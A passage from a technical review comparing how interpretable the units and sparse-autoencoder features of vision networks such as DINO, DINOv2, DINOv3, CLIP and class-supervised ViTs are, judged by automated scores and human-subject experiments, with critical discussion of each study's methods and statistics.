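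DINOv2 had at least one dimension above 0.70 for nine of the 12 groups, and ViT-Base did for 11. Nalagatla and colleagues report a median of 5 such dimensions per group for DINOv2 and 12 for ViT-Base, but the medians calculated from their full table are 3.5 and 13. When they combined 50 dimensions to separate animals from everything else, the AUC was 0.831 for DINOv2 and 0.977 for ViT-Base.

The paper attributes these differences to the training objective, but the networks were also trained on different images. ViT-Base was trained on ImageNet, and DINOv2 on a far larger collection. The test also favors ViT-Base, because the 12 groups consist of labels it was trained to tell apart. The gap between the two networks' best dimensions is largest for dogs, which account for more than a tenth of those labels. For primates, furniture and food, DINOv2's best dimension is slightly better.

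A trained probe removes much of the gap on animals. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each dimension, scored 0.931 on DINOv2 and 0.978 on ViT-Base. DINOv2 evidently contains most of the information, but in a form that is harder to extract by counting signs.

Some of the dimensions above 0.70 may be due to chance, since only 12 of the photographs show furniture. A dimension that is positive for half of all images passes if it has the same sign for at least 11 of those 12. That would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time, so around five of the 768 dimensions should pass, which is close to the counts in both networks. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 30 primate dimensions. In the second-to-last layer, every group had a dimension above 0.70 in both networks and scored higher than random groups of images, so DINOv2's shortfall depends partly on which layer is tested.

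A unit with a good AUC can still be hard to interpret. The primate dimension in the example above would be positive for about 14 of the 18 primate images, but also for about 157 of the other 982. Fewer than one in ten of the images where it is positive would show a primate.

### Networks trained on a child's video

Most comparisons of training methods also differ in the images used. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by analysing two networks trained on the same 200 or so hours of video, recorded by a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. CVCL learned to match video frames with what adults were saying to the child at the time, much as CLIP matches images with captions. DINO-S was trained with DINO's self-supervised method, without speech. Both networks use ResNeXt-50,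 a variant of ResNet.

Ke and colleagues named the units using CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to score how well each of about 30,000 words fits each test image, then gives a unit the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across the images. To test the names, they took the unit that best matched a word such as "rug", showed the network pictures of a rug and three other objects, and counted the answer as correct if the rug activated the unit most. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

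| Network | Training | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | Child's video with speech | 77.8 |
| DINO-S | Child's video alone | 77.7 |
| CLIP | Captioned web images | 89.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet class labels | 91.9 |

The speech made no visible difference. CVCL scored 79.5% on objects named in the speech and 76.8% on the rest, while DINO-S scored 77.5% and 78.0%. The networks trained on larger and more varied image collections did much better, whether trained with captions or class labels, which suggests the choice of images mattered more here than the kind of supervision.

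Speech to a small child is weak language supervision, though. There were only 37,500 utterances for 600,285 frames, and adults often talk about things that are out of view. Better captions might have helped more.

The unit names also need some caution, because CLIP-Dissect gives every unit a best-matching word, even if the unit has no clear meaning. It matched units to about 28% of the 200 kinds of object in a version of CVCL with random weights, compared with just under half in the trained one. The picture test helps check these names, but it covers only the objects that were matched to a unit, and Ke and colleagues used the same picture collection to help choose the units.

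### How concepts connect across layers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) compared CLIP, DINO and a class-supervised ViT by tracing how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in the next. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the network's computation using a few active features at a time. Its weights show how strongly each feature feeds into later ones. They multiplied each weight by how often the two features it connects were active together, and called the resulting map a concept circuit.

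CLIP's strongest connections were in its deep layers, and DINO's were between its shallow and middle layers, where features tend to represent colours and textures. In the class-supervised network, most connections joined neighbouring layers, and a cat feature appeared by layer 8 of 12.

To check the circuits, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important features for a class with their average values. Classification accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in CLIP, from 70% to 44% in the class-supervised network, and from 76% to 62% in DINO. DINO may spread its evidence over more features, which would make its decisions harder to explain with a short list. But they tuned the transcoder's settings on CLIP and reused them for the other two networks, so the transcoder may have captured DINO less well. Their method also covers only part of a transformer's computation, and people still have to decide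 what each feature means.

### Finding objects without labels

DINO became well known largely because of its attention maps. In a vision transformer, each patch gathers information from other patches, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The CLS token summarizes the image, and its attention map shows which patches contribute most to that summary. In DINO's last layer, these maps often trace the outline of an object, although DINO was trained without any outlines.

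*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* compared the image patches that held 60% of the attention with hand-drawn outlines of objects. The best head had an IoU of 45.9% in DINO, 27.3% in a class-supervised network and 22.0% in an untrained one. *ViTAMINS* (2026) shows that other self-supervised methods produce similar attention maps.

Class-supervised networks can contain information about objects even when their attention maps are poor. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six kinds of training in *Teaching Matters* and found that every network separated objects from the background by its early-to-middle layers. In the later layers of CLIP and the class-supervised network, attention broke up into scattered, repeating patterns, but the features kept improving. The last layer's attention map can also miss information in DINO. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric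 Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) reports that combining selected heads locates objects more accurately.

DINO's successors are worse at finding objects in this way, though they do better on many tasks when given a trained output layer. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, tested all three generations with TokenCut, which needs no training. TokenCut splits an image into two groups of similar patches by comparing the patches' keys, the activations that attention uses to match patches with one another.

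To find out why the newer models failed, the researchers gave them images of pure noise. Patches of noise have nothing in common, so the keys should show no pattern across the image. Instead, a few directions formed smooth waves or grids. The effect was faint in DINO and strong in DINOv2 and DINOv3. On real photographs, 2% of the directions accounted for 65% of the variation between patches in DINOv3-Base, so patches resembled each other because of this built-in pattern rather than because they belonged to the same object.

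Lin and colleagues then scaled these directions down to match the others. The table's photograph columns give the percentage of images in which the predicted box matched an object, and its video column gives the average overlap with the object's outline.

| Network | VOC07 photographs | COCO photographs | DAVIS video |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-Base | 68.7 | 59.0 | 77.6 |
| DINOv2-Base | 47.7 | 40.4 | 43.7 |
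| DINOv2-Base, scaled | 65.4 | 55.6 | 71.1 |
| DINOv3-Base | 42.5 | 27.0 | 22.9 |
| DINOv3-Base, scaled | 68.1 | 58.7 | 77.0 |

Scaling down the same number of random directions did not help. Adding DINOv3's pattern to DINO's keys made DINO fail in the same way. Both results suggest that the newer networks still encode the objects but a few strong directions hide them.

The likely cause is a task that DINOv2 and DINOv3 added to DINO's training, in which the network predicts the features of image patches hidden from it. Lin and colleagues trained two small networks that differed only in this task. The network trained with the task kept strong built-in patterns and was worse at finding objects, but it classified images by their nearest neighbours more accurately (69.7% against 66.3%).

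A linear probe does not detect the problem, because it can compensate for the rescaling by changing its weights, just as it can for a rotation. DINOv3-Base scored 77.2% on ImageNet both before and after the rescaling. A person looking at one unit's activation map cannot make this correction. If most of the variation between patches comes from a built-in pattern, many of the maps probably show that pattern more clearly than any object. Lin and colleagues did not test this on individual units.

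## Nine networks: people predict which image activates a unit

Laina and colleagues tested people on clusters of images, which reflect a whole layer. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict the responses of single units in nine networks, seven trained with class labels and two with captions. People did about equally well on all nine. A later control experiment showed that some of people's success came from a shortcut, which helped more with one network than with another.

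### What a participant does

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The participant sees nine reference images on the right of the screen that strongly activate a unit, and nine on the left that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks which one goes with the images on the right, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then sees the correct answer.

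For the imaginary unit that responds to thin round rims, the images on the right might show wheels and plates, and the images on the left might show grass and fur. If the new photographs showed a wall clock and a lawn, most people would pick the clock, even without knowing what a neural network is. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had worked with neural networks and people who had not.

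The first experiment had ten participants and used GoogLeNet, the class-supervised network also known as InceptionV1. With photographs as reference images, people chose correctly 92% of the time. With no reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the new photographs alone provided little information about the correct choice.

The researchers mainly wanted to test synthetic images and included photographs only as a baseline. A program makes a synthetic image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Photographs contain a lot that the unit may ignore. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it will also show beaks, claws and sky, while a synthetic image should show mostly feathers. Yet people scored only 82% with synthetic images, and their correct answers took 3.7 seconds longer on average.

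A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images. Given one activating image, people scored 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image. Given nine activating and nine non-activating images, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Three people in the study said the non-activating images were important to their choices.

### Nine networks, similar scores

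Zimmermann and colleagues chose networks that differed in size, design and training. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 differed in the width and number of their layers, and ViT-B/32 was a vision transformer. Robust ResNet-50 was trained to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool it. The last two were versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 with CLIP-style training on 400 million captioned images, while the class-supervised versions learned from about a million ImageNet photographs.

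The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person did at least five practice trials, then 40 real ones mixed with five very easy ones to check their attention. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, covering 767 units. The researchers analyzed the 76,000 responses that passed every quality check, with 30 people judging each unit.

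People scored about 80% on every network when the reference images were photographs, but Zimmermann and colleagues describe GoogLeNet as more interpretable than the other eight. Colin and colleagues report scores for two of those eight, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

Larger networks did no better, and neither did networks trained on more images or on captions. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet but scored lower. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but with photographs, accuracy was unrelated to how well people could predict the units.

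The study was too small to detect slight differences. Zimmermann and colleagues decided in advance that a gap of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and chose the number of units accordingly. In their pilot study, the scores of individual units had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 84 units per network, the standard error of the difference between two networks is then roughly

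$$15\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{84}}\approx 2.3\ \text{points}$$

The three-point gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 could easily be due to which units the researchers happened to pick.

Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did for all seven networks tested with both. The researchers didn't test synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. Earlier work suggested that the kind of training used for Robust ResNet-50 produces clearer synthetic images. Its synthetic images helped people more than those of most other networks, but less than its photographs did. People's confident answers were more often correct than their less confident ones for almost every network with photographs, but for at most two networks with synthetic images.

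### Harder pairs of images

The standard trials use only the extremes of a unit's range. The researchers ranked ImageNet's training images by how strongly each one activated the unit. They used the top 180 as activating reference images and the next 20 as the new photographs that participants had to pick out. A score of 80% therefore describes how well people understand a unit's response to its top 200 images, out of more than 1.2 million. Gale and colleagues' Monarch butterfly unit would probably score very high on such trials, even though most Monarchs activate it much less than its top images do.

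Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version by choosing less extreme new photographs and keeping the same reference images. In the mildest version, the activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about 12,000 images activated the unit more strongly. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images they fell almost to chance. With photographs as references, scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. A unit that people predicted well in the easy trials did not necessarily stay predictable in the hard ones.

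The harder trials could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its peak and to something else at moderate levels. The researchers checked 15 GoogLeNet units and found that their activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of high values. That makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a polysemantic unit could respond most strongly to cat faces and a little less to car fronts and still have a smooth distribution. But people who had seen only the cat faces would then have misunderstood the unit, so it would be fair for the harder trials to penalize that misunderstanding.

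### Replacing people with a similarity score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look. DreamSim combines several vision networks and has been adjusted to match human judgements.

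Let $E^+$ be the activating reference images and $E^-$ the non-activating ones. Let $q^+$ be the new photograph that activates the unit and $q^-$ the one that doesn't. The program calculates $s(q,E)$, the average similarity between a photograph and a set of reference images. With the terms of the published formula regrouped, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\underbrace{s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^-,E^+)}_{\text{match to activating images}}+\underbrace{s(q^-,E^-)-s(q^+,E^-)}_{\text{match to non-activating images}}\big]\Big)$$

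The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and zero becomes 0.5. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises, and the researchers fitted it to human scores for 5% of the units. Suppose the clock has a similarity of 0.6 to the activating images and 0.4 to the non-activating images, while the lawn has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The two parts are then 0.2 and 0.1. Their sum is positive, so the program gives the clock a probability above 0.5. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such trials.

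For single units, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores. The highest correlation the researchers could expect was about 0.82, because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of a unit's true score. They also took the 42 untested units that the program rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 new participants. People did much better on the units rated easy, and the correlation between the program's scores and theirs was 0.85.

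For whole networks the correlation was 0.98, calculated over 14 averages because two of the nine networks appear at several levels of difficulty. Scores are much lower on harder trials, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so this result is weaker evidence that the program can rank networks whose scores are nearly equal.

With that caution, the table below shows how the program ranks the nine networks. The harder pairs in the last column come from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations.

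| Network | Training | Rank, standard pairs | Rank, harder pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Class labels | 1 | 1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Captions | 2 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 3 | 6 |
| WideResNet-50 | Class labels | 4 | 5 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Class labels | 5 | 3 |
| DenseNet-201 | Class labels | 6 | 4 |
| ViT-B/32 | Class labels | 7 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Class labels | 8 | 9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Captions | 9 | 8 |

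The human study sampled GoogLeNet's units only from the last layers of its main blocks, while the samples from most of the other convolutional networks included normalization layers, which tend to score lower. GoogLeNet also comes first in the automated ranking, which covers far more of each network's units, so its lead is probably not just a result of that sampling.

Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet again near the top. The best units were about equally predictable in every network, and networks differed mainly in how many very unpredictable units they had. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation about −0.5). Wider layers tended to score higher, as expected if superposition makes units harder to read, but the relationship was weak across individual layers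 (correlation about 0.26 for convolutional and linear layers).

The researchers also tracked the average score of a ResNet-50 through training. It was above chance before training began, apparently because many of the untrained units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through ImageNet, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple patterns, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a unit can score highly because it detects a simple pattern, and knowing that may be of little use to someone trying to understand how the network recognises a school bus.

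All these tests assess single units. Colin and colleagues object that many units are polysemantic, and they prefer to test features found by a sparse autoencoder. The evidence from the automated score is mixed. In one layer of ResNet-50, the units averaged 0.854 and the best autoencoder's features averaged 0.922. In a layer of GoogLeNet whose units already averaged 0.912, autoencoders made little difference.

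### A control with uninformative images

Participants can succeed at the forced choice without understanding what activates a unit. If the non-activating images all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, a participant who picks the other photograph will probably be right, whatever the unit responds to.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps by repeating the test for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 with different reference images. They replaced the activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), and 46 people scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32 over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%).

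Subtracting these baselines from the published scores reverses the order of the two networks:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score (%) | 83 | 80 |
| Score with uninformative images (%) | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible gain (%) | 57.5 | 56.9 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from different networks are not comparable. That seems right, but the reversed order is no more reliable than the original one. The new gap of 3.4 points is also small compared with the uncertainty from testing only 84 units per network. The order also depends on the method of correction. Dividing each network's gain over its baseline by the largest possible gain gives almost the same result for both, 23 / 40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4 / 46.4 for ViT-B/32 (last row of the table). This second method makes sense if people use elimination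 only when they don't understand the unit. The data are not strong evidence that either network is easier to interpret.

It is also debatable whether elimination is always a fault in the test. Many units can take negative values, and someone who notices that corn strongly suppresses a unit has learned something about it. But they still don't know what the unit detects, which is what most people want from an interpretable unit.

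The automated score has the same problem, because the second part of its formula directly rewards elimination. If the activating images were uninformative, the first part would be close to zero, but $p$ would still exceed 0.5 whenever the non-activating photograph resembled the non-activating images. The automated score closely matches human scores, but this does not rule out the problem, since human scores also reflect elimination. Nobody has published uninformative-image baselines for the other seven networks, so it is unknown how much elimination affects the overall ranking.

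### Captions and class labels

Two of the network designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, appear in both caption-trained and label-trained versions, so the two kinds of training can be compared directly. People predicted the units about equally well in both versions of each design. In the automated ranking, captions did better than labels for ResNet-50 but worse for ViT-B/32, with both standard and harder pairs. Captions therefore do not seem to make units consistently easier or harder to predict.

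The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions, though, because the CLIP networks were also trained on hundreds of times as many images. A benefit from captions could have offset harm from the different images, or the reverse. The 2024 paper also states that all the networks it scored had at least been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the CLIP networks in its ranking may have had some class supervision.

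Training on captions may affect which layers contain the predictable units. In the human study, later layers of the CLIP networks tended to score higher than earlier ones. The correlation between depth and score was 0.64 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.39 for CLIP ResNet-50, compared with 0.26 and 0.16 for the class-supervised versions. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. An average over randomly chosen layers would not show such a change.

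Neither study tested a purely self-supervised network. A few of the 835 networks, such as BEiT v2 and ConvNeXt V2, were first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, but were then trained on ImageNet's class labels. The claim that training makes little difference to interpretability is therefore based on networks that nearly all learned from labels, and it can't be extended to DINOv2 or DINOv3. To include those two, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with tasks in which people locate and describe a network's features.

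## Six vision transformers: people locate and describe features

In these tasks, participants judged features found by a sparse autoencoder, with no wrong answer on the screen to rule out. Colin and colleagues compared two networks trained on class labels, two trained on captions and two trained by self-supervision. This is the most direct human comparison of the three kinds of training so far. Participants did best on the larger class-supervised network, but it is less clear that the labels were the reason.

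### Single units against learned directions

An earlier experiment supports testing features instead of units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the forced-choice test on single units and on learned directions from the same layers.

They started with 80 units in ResNet-50, based on the sample that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and split the layer's activity on those images into ten directions, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each pattern of activity only by adding parts. They kept the direction that was strongest on the most images. One group of participants then judged the units, and another judged the matching directions.

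People could answer the first version of the test by elimination. The second version made this harder by taking the non-activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the activating ones, or from related categories. A third version repeated the second on VGG16, an older class-supervised network. In all, 392 people passed the quality checks.

| Test | Single units (% correct) | Learned directions (% correct) |
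|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original version | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1 | 81.5 |

People did better with the learned directions than with the units in all three tests, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The directions also mattered to the networks' answers at least as much as the units did, so the patterns were relevant as well as easy to see.

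Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers chose the directions. They picked the most common of ten patterns in a unit's top images, which leaves out whatever else the unit responds to. That is a fair way to show that a polysemantic unit contains a cleaner pattern, but it doesn't show that every direction in the layer would be as easy to recognise.

The choice between units and directions also changed the ranking of the networks. With single units, ResNet-50 and VGG16 were about equal, while with learned directions ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead. The automated score described in the previous section favours VGG16 (89.3% against 87.4%). Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, so that testing its units one at a time understates how interpretable it is. To check, they measured how concentrated each direction's weights were, using a formula by Hoyer:

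$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

Here $x$ is the list of $n$ weights, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. $H$ is 1 if all the weight is on one unit and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. $H$ averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction with equal weights on 100 units and none on the rest would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 86 units would score 0.45. Most directions in both networks were therefore far from being single units.

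Non-negative matrix factorisation needs activations that are never negative, but the final layers of vision transformers produce negative values too, so the 2026 study used SAEs instead. The 2024 paper had noted that SAE results are sensitive to the training settings.

### How the researchers chose the features

The two class-supervised networks were ViT-S and ViT-B, a small and a medium-sized vision transformer. The other four were the ViT-B versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. Colin and colleagues call these four "foundation models", meaning large networks that engineers adapt to many tasks.

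For each network, they trained an SAE on the final layer's activity for every patch of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The SAE had ten times as many features as the layer had units, or 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others. It was a TopK autoencoder, which kept the 38 strongest features for each patch and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing non-zero entries as the simplest kind of SAE does.

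Most of those features would rarely matter to the network's answers, so the researchers selected the ones that did. They trained a linear probe on each network to predict ImageNet classes. They then grouped the 1,000 classes into 559 broader ones and picked one image at random from each. For each image, they multiplied every feature's activation by how much the predicted class's score would change if the feature became slightly stronger. They used the three features with the highest results in the study.

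This gave 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per network, all based on the same images. The researchers left out features that were active on more than 10% of patches. Some features were among the top three for several images, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B, with almost 5,900 in total. Most features had only one or a few trials. In a pilot study, a network's average was steadier when people judged more features than when they judged each feature more often.

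### Clicking on the right place

Each trial began with three hints about a feature: a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes. The participant then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The instructions warned that the feature might not be about the main object.

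The score compares the click with a RISE heatmap of the new photograph, which participants did not see. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click. Let $p_\mu$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex]0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

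A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. Suppose a feature responds to a turtle's shell, and 70% of the photograph's pixels are at or below the average, so $p_\mu$ is 0.7. A click on the shell at the 94th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.3, or 0.90. A click on the grass at the 35th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.7, or 0.25. The researchers call a network's median score its localizability.

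In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues stated that a random click scores 0.5 on average, which is true only if half the pixels are below the average. The expected score is 0.75 − 0.5$p_\mu$, or 0.40 in the turtle example. The later version drops the claim. The error probably doesn't explain the study's results. Heatmaps with a small hot area tend to have a high $p_\mu$, which lowers the expected score of a random click. The formula therefore puts networks with such heatmaps at a slight disadvantage, but they still did better.

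More seriously, people might do well without understanding the hints. In most ImageNet photographs the main object is easy to spot, and the researchers chose features that mattered for naming that object. Someone who ignored the hints and always clicked on the main object might score well above 0.5. This shortcut would help most with networks whose features cover the whole object. Colin and colleagues ran a control for the forced-choice test but report no similar one for the clicking test. They could have measured how much the shortcut raises scores by showing people the hints for a different feature.

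### Describing the feature

In the second task, people saw the same hints and wrote a short description of the feature, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This task used about 300 features per network, spread evenly from easiest to hardest to locate.

The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. One score, plausibility, measures how well a description matches the images that activate the feature. They cut out a small square around the point where the feature was most active in each of the nine photographs, then used CLIP to turn the squares and the description into lists of numbers. The score is the average cosine similarity between the description's list and those of the nine squares. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In practice, even a good description has a fairly low CLIP similarity to an image. The scores ranged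 from 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with images from a different feature scored 0.19.

Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of a feature were. The language model MPNet turned each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of descriptions. For example, "stripes" would score higher when paired with "striped pattern" than with "zebra legs".

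People can agree on a description that is wrong, as Gale and colleagues found with the unit that volunteers called "dogs". Measuring plausibility helps only partly, because it compares the description with the feature's top images. If a feature responds to eyes and all nine photographs show owls, people would probably agree on "owl" and find it plausible. Neither score would show that the feature also responds to cats, though the clicking task might if the new photograph showed a cat.

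### What people could locate and name

About 440 people took part. The results come from about 13,400 responses by the 377 who passed the quality checks. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short companion paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports that 228 people did the clicking task, or about 40 per network. That leaves 149 for the descriptions.

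| Network | Training | Locating (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervision | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervision | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

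ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on locating, plausibility and agreement. ViT-S did too, though its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP on locating was less than one point. The plausibility gaps are small in raw scores but larger when measured from chance. ViT-B scored 0.083 above chance and SigLIP 0.063.

Networks trained on captions and those trained by self-supervision averaged almost the same on locating features, 75.6% and 75.3%. The differences within each kind of training were much larger, with DINOv3 beating DINOv2 by 8.6 points and CLIP beating SigLIP by 8.3. Both gaps exceed ViT-B's 6.3-point lead over the best foundation model. Whether a network learned from captions or from images alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily people can locate its features.

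People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet these had the lowest scores for locating and agreement and the second-lowest for plausibility. This may be because a feature's top images share an obvious subject while the feature itself responds to something else in them. People would then confidently write down the subject and click in the wrong place. Whatever the cause, a researcher who looks through DINOv2's features and feels they make sense could easily be mistaken. This matters because, as Colin and colleagues point out, other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

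### Locality, broad categories and performance

The researchers then looked for network properties that correlated with these scores. One was locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image. They measured it by applying Hoyer's formula to the heatmaps, with pixels in place of weights. In a map of 10,000 pixels, a feature equally active on 2,500 pixels and inactive elsewhere scores about 0.51, while one equally active on only 100 pixels scores about 0.91.

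Another was agreement with people about which things are similar. In an odd-one-out task, people see three images and choose the one least like the other two. Some triplets span broad categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass. Others test finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly. The six networks matched people's choices on 84% to 88% of the fine triplets, but on only 41% to 51% of the broad ones, where guessing would match 33%.

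The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the three human scores. THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS are collections of human similarity judgements. Segmentation means labelling every pixel with the object it belongs to, and grouping means working out which patches belong to the same object.

| Property of the network | Locating | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
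| Broad similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Broad similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Only the first two rows are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that locality and broad similarity predict interpretability, and that performance doesn't.

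All of these correlations are based on only six networks, so a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study reports 33 correlations, so one or two would probably reach that threshold by chance. Locality reaches it on all three scores, which is unlikely to be luck, but the study can't separate locality from other properties that the same networks share.

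The evidence that performance is irrelevant is much weaker. Accuracy and segmentation both correlate negatively with every human score, and the correlation between segmentation and plausibility is nearly significant. The paper describes its figures as Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the networks, but its values for locating match the Pearson correlations calculated from the companion paper's table. Pearson correlations also depend on the size of the differences between networks. Spearman correlations calculated from the same table are about 0.77 between locating and broad similarity, and about −0.75 between locating and ImageNet accuracy. These are almost equally strong and neither is significant, so it would be odd to accept the link with broad similarity and dismiss the one with accuracy. More accurate networks may well have features that are harder to interpret,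 as Zimmermann and colleagues' automated scores for 835 networks also suggested.

The link with locality is more convincing, but it may come partly from the design of the tests. A heatmap with one small hot area gives people a clear hint and a clear target, while a diffuse heatmap gives them neither. A feature that responds to kitchens as a whole could be easy to name but have no obvious place to click. The agreement score is least affected by this problem because it depends only on the words people wrote, but they had still seen the heatmaps before writing.

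### Are the labels responsible?

ViT-B differs from the foundation models in more than its labels. The paper doesn't specify which images the two class-supervised networks were trained on, but the ViT-B in the human study reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Hugging Face's *Searching for better (Full) ImageNet ViT Baselines* (2024) lists a ready-made ViT-B at 84.5% that was first trained on a larger version of the dataset with about 21,000 classes. The ViT-B in the human study was therefore probably trained on the standard 1.28 million images alone, although the two figures may come from different ways of testing.

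DINOv2 trained on about a hundred times as many images, but nearly four fifths of them came from ImageNet's larger version or were chosen because they resembled ImageNet images, according to *DINOv2* (2023). For DINOv3, the developers selected images from public Instagram posts and added standard research collections. *DINOv3* reports that 10% of training batches contained only standard ImageNet images. Both self-supervised networks had therefore trained on plenty of photographs like the ones in the test, so unfamiliar images are unlikely to explain their lower scores. But they had also trained on many other kinds of images, and a network that has to represent a billion varied images may need features that people find hard to recognise, whether or not it trains with labels. To tell whether the variety of images or the lack of labels explains the lower scores, researchers would need to train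 networks of one design on the same images with different tasks, as Ke and colleagues did with the child's video.

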